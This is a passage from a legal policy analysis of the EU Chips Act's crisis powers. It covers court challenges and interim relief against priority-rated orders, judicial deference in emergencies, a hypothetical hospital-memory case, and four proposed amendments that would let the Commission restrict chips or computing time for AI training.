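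Individual concern means the order affects the developer because of something that distinguishes it from everyone else. An existing contract could be enough, particularly if the Commission knew about it and had to take it into account. The General Court's December 2026 judgment is encouraging for developers, because Ineos and Dow won even though the Commission had sent its decision to the German authority, but that decision identified their plants. If an order identified the developer's wafers, the developer could sue much more easily and would have better evidence of misuse of powers.

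If the developer could not sue directly, it could claim damages from the plant in a national court. The plant would rely on its exemption under Article 26(7), and the developer would argue that the order behind the exemption was invalid. The national court could not annul the order, but it could ask the Court of Justice to rule on its validity.

Member states do not have to show individual concern, so a government that lost the vote on the crisis stage could challenge the decision directly.

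Suing does not suspend an order. A judgment could take well over a year, by which time a 12-month crisis stage might have ended. The claimant can ask the president of the court for interim relief under Articles 278 and 279 of the Treaty, and in very urgent cases the president can suspend a measure before hearing the other side. The claimant has to satisfy three conditions:

- Its case must look reasonably strong at first sight.
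- It must be likely to suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment.
- Its interest in suspending the order must outweigh the interests on the other side.

The developer would probably fail on the second condition. The courts usually treat lost money as reparable because a claimant can seek damages later, but they make an exception when the loss threatens the company's survival. A large developer whose accelerators arrived a month late would struggle to show such a threat. The developer might also fail on the third condition if suspending the order left hospitals without equipment.

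A plant close to bankruptcy would have a better chance of interim relief. It could also argue that the hardship rule in Article 26(6) barred the order.

### How much freedom the courts allow in an emergency

The case for deferring to the Commission and the Council is fairly strong. In 2015, the Council decided to relocate 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states. Slovakia and Hungary argued that the decision was neither suitable nor necessary as a response to the migration crisis, but the Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed their challenges entirely in 2017.

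According to the European Database of Asylum Law's *Joined Cases C-643/15 and C-647/15 Slovak Republic and Hungary v Council*, the Court held that EU institutions need broad discretion when they make complex assessments, particularly political ones. PILA's *CJEU dismisses actions brought by Slovakia and Hungary* (2017) adds that a claimant can challenge such an assessment only if it was manifestly incorrect on the information available at the time. The low number of relocations that followed did not make the decision unlawful.

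Başak Çalı, a legal scholar, similarly concluded in the Hertie School's *2 questions for Başak Çalı on what EU top court ruling means* that the Council has a margin of discretion to decide both what an emergency is and how to respond.

The same reasoning could protect a decision to activate the crisis stage. If the Council had good data that hospitals were running out of chips, a court would probably not annul the decision just because the shortage later turned out to be milder than expected. An order that ended up helping few hospitals could also be lawful.

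Courts may also be more willing to uphold emergency measures because they are temporary. In an October 2026 opinion, Athanasios Rantos, an Advocate General who advises the Court of Justice, considered a 2022 emergency levy on energy companies' surplus profits lawful as an urgent, temporary and proportionate response to the energy crisis (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Rantos*, 2026). His opinion does not bind the Court.

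Discretion over how to deal with a shortage does not extend to pursuing a different aim. The courts would also probably examine a priority-rated order more closely than a Council decision to activate the crisis stage, because working out whether a supplier needs 500 wafers or 2,000 is mostly arithmetic, while deciding whether a chip shortage seriously harms Europe's health system takes complex judgment.

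### A mixed case: memory for hospitals

Suppose AI demand for memory leaves makers of hospital equipment unable to get ordinary DRAM. They have used up their stocks and cannot finish scanners and patient monitors, so the Council activates the crisis stage. Suppose also that the EU has a large memory plant that must accept priority-rated orders, though it has none today. The plant makes both ordinary DRAM and the high-bandwidth memory that the example developer's accelerators depend on.

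The equipment makers need 1.8 million memory chips. If each wafer provides 900, the Commission has to order 2,000 wafers. If each wafer of high-bandwidth memory provides 480 working chips and each accelerator needs 96, the same 2,000 wafers could have supplied memory for 10,000 accelerators. If the plant took every wafer from the developer's order, the developer could be short of memory for 20% of its 50,000 accelerators until the plant caught up.

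If the Commission's AI experts wrote in an internal email that the delay would be "a useful pause", the order would still probably be lawful, because the pause would be a welcome side effect and not the main purpose. The hospitals' need is real, the quantity matches it, and the Commission would have had good reason to issue the same order if the wafers had been meant for games consoles.

The Court of Justice takes a comparable approach when it decides whether EU lawmakers have used the right treaty article. In *Treibhausgasemissionen* (2026), a judgment of 12 November on climate laws, the Court looked at each law's aim and content, not its likely effects, which it considered speculative. That is a different legal question, but it supports the view that an order for hospitals would not be unlawful merely because it slowed AI.

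The answer changes if the Commission orders 10,000 wafers, five times what the hospitals need. It might justify a modest margin for defects or further hospital demand, but not that much. A court could annul the order as disproportionate, and the excess would also be evidence that the Commission really wanted to delay the accelerators.

If the equipment makers find another supplier before production starts, the Commission would have to withdraw or reduce the order, because the full order would no longer be necessary. If it insisted on the full amount to keep the developer waiting, that purpose would be hard to defend.

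Even the lawful order might not slow the developer, because the plant could still choose to delay a laptop maker instead.

### Four changes that would make the Act a tool over AI compute

Parliament and the Council could make these changes in the current Act or, more easily, in the Commission's 2026 proposal, which they are already considering.

| Change | Articles in the 2023 Act | Articles in the 2026 proposal |
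|---|---|---|
| A trigger based on danger | 23(1) and 24(2) | 39(1) and 40(2) |
| Coverage of computing services | 2(21), 26 and 27 | The definition of a crisis-relevant product, 42 and 43 |
| A power to forbid supply | A new article after 27, with changes to 24(1) and 33 | A new article after 43, with changes to 40(1) and 51 |
| Wider addressees | 26(1) | 42(1) |

#### A trigger based on danger

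An amendment to Article 23(1) could let the Council activate the crisis stage if training or running an AI model posed a serious and imminent threat to critical sectors. This would have to be an alternative to the existing conditions, which require a shortage. Article 24(2) would also need to allow measures against a threat that had not yet caused any disruption.

The main objection is that this would turn a law about chip supply into a security law. The crisis rules rest on Article 114 of the Treaty, which is for improving the EU's internal market, and national security remains the member states' responsibility. The Court of Justice looks at a law's aim and content when it reviews the legal basis, so the new aim would also have to fit Article 114.

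Supporters could reply that the AI Act also relies on Article 114 and already covers large-scale risks from AI models. If Germany banned a training run and France allowed it, companies would face different rules in the same market. This is a reasonable argument for common rules, though it also suggests the AI Act might be a better place for the new trigger.

Deciding what evidence the Council needed would be harder, because a shortage shows up in stocks and late deliveries, whereas a model's danger may depend on what it could do in the future. The amendment could require independent experts to evaluate the model before the Council votes, but they would have little to test if the developer had only just begun training.

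#### Coverage of computing services

Parliament and the Council could add computing capacity to the definition of a crisis-relevant product in Article 2(21) and adapt Articles 26 and 27 to cover services. During a shortage, the Commission could then reserve part of a data centre for hospitals, if it could also give orders to the operator.

Computing time is much easier to redirect than chips. If the Commission reserved 10,000 of the developer's accelerators for 30 days, hospitals could get up to 7.2 million accelerator-hours without waiting months for a plant to change production, and the developer could have the accelerators back on day 31. The developer might object that this would interrupt work already under way, while a normal priority-rated order mostly affects chips that a plant has not yet made. The amendment could require notice so that the developer had time to save its training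 run.

By itself, this change would only let the Commission redirect computing time to someone who needed it. It could not leave the accelerators idle.

#### A power to forbid supply

A new article after Article 27 could let the Commission forbid a company to supply chips or computing time to a named project, or limit how much it supplies. Article 24(1) would have to list this power among the emergency tools, and Article 33 would need a penalty for breaking the ban. The US government's power to set a maximum quantity for a particular use is a possible model.

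A ban would be the most serious interference with the freedom to conduct a business. A plant that fills a priority-rated order is at least paid for its chips, but a ban could leave a data-centre operator with empty capacity and a developer with nothing.

EU law can prohibit an economic activity if the ban meets the proportionality test in *Fedesa*. The new article could require the Commission to try milder measures, such as blocking an extra 10,000 accelerators, before stopping the whole training run. It could also limit each ban to, say, 60 days and provide compensation if the threat turned out to be unfounded. These safeguards would make the power easier to defend in court, but the developer might still move its work outside the EU.

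#### Wider addressees

Article 26(1) could cover chip designers, server makers and data-centre operators, even if they had no special EU status and had not accepted the duty in return for public money. The December 2026 judgment on chemical plants is a good reason to name all three expressly rather than rely on an implied power.

Companies would object that most of those that can now be given priority-rated orders agreed to this in return for subsidies or other benefits. A duty for everyone could discourage investment in Europe, as German industry warned about the original draft. Supporters could point out that Article 26(3) already applies to some companies that never agreed to the duty. They could also limit the new duty to operators with, for example, at least 10,000 accelerators, which would exempt almost every ordinary data centre.

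#### Which changes would be enough?

If there were no shortage, the Commission would need all four changes to stop the example developer's current training run. It could block delivery of the developer's 50,000 accelerators on order without the change on computing services, because accelerators already count as semiconductors, but it would still need the new trigger, the power to forbid supply and authority over the chip designer or server maker. Even these changes might not be enough for chips that never entered the EU.

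The Commission's proposal contains none of the four changes. It is less clear whether any member of Parliament or national government has proposed one. BILL's tracker listed no amendments in November 2026, but it could easily have missed them.
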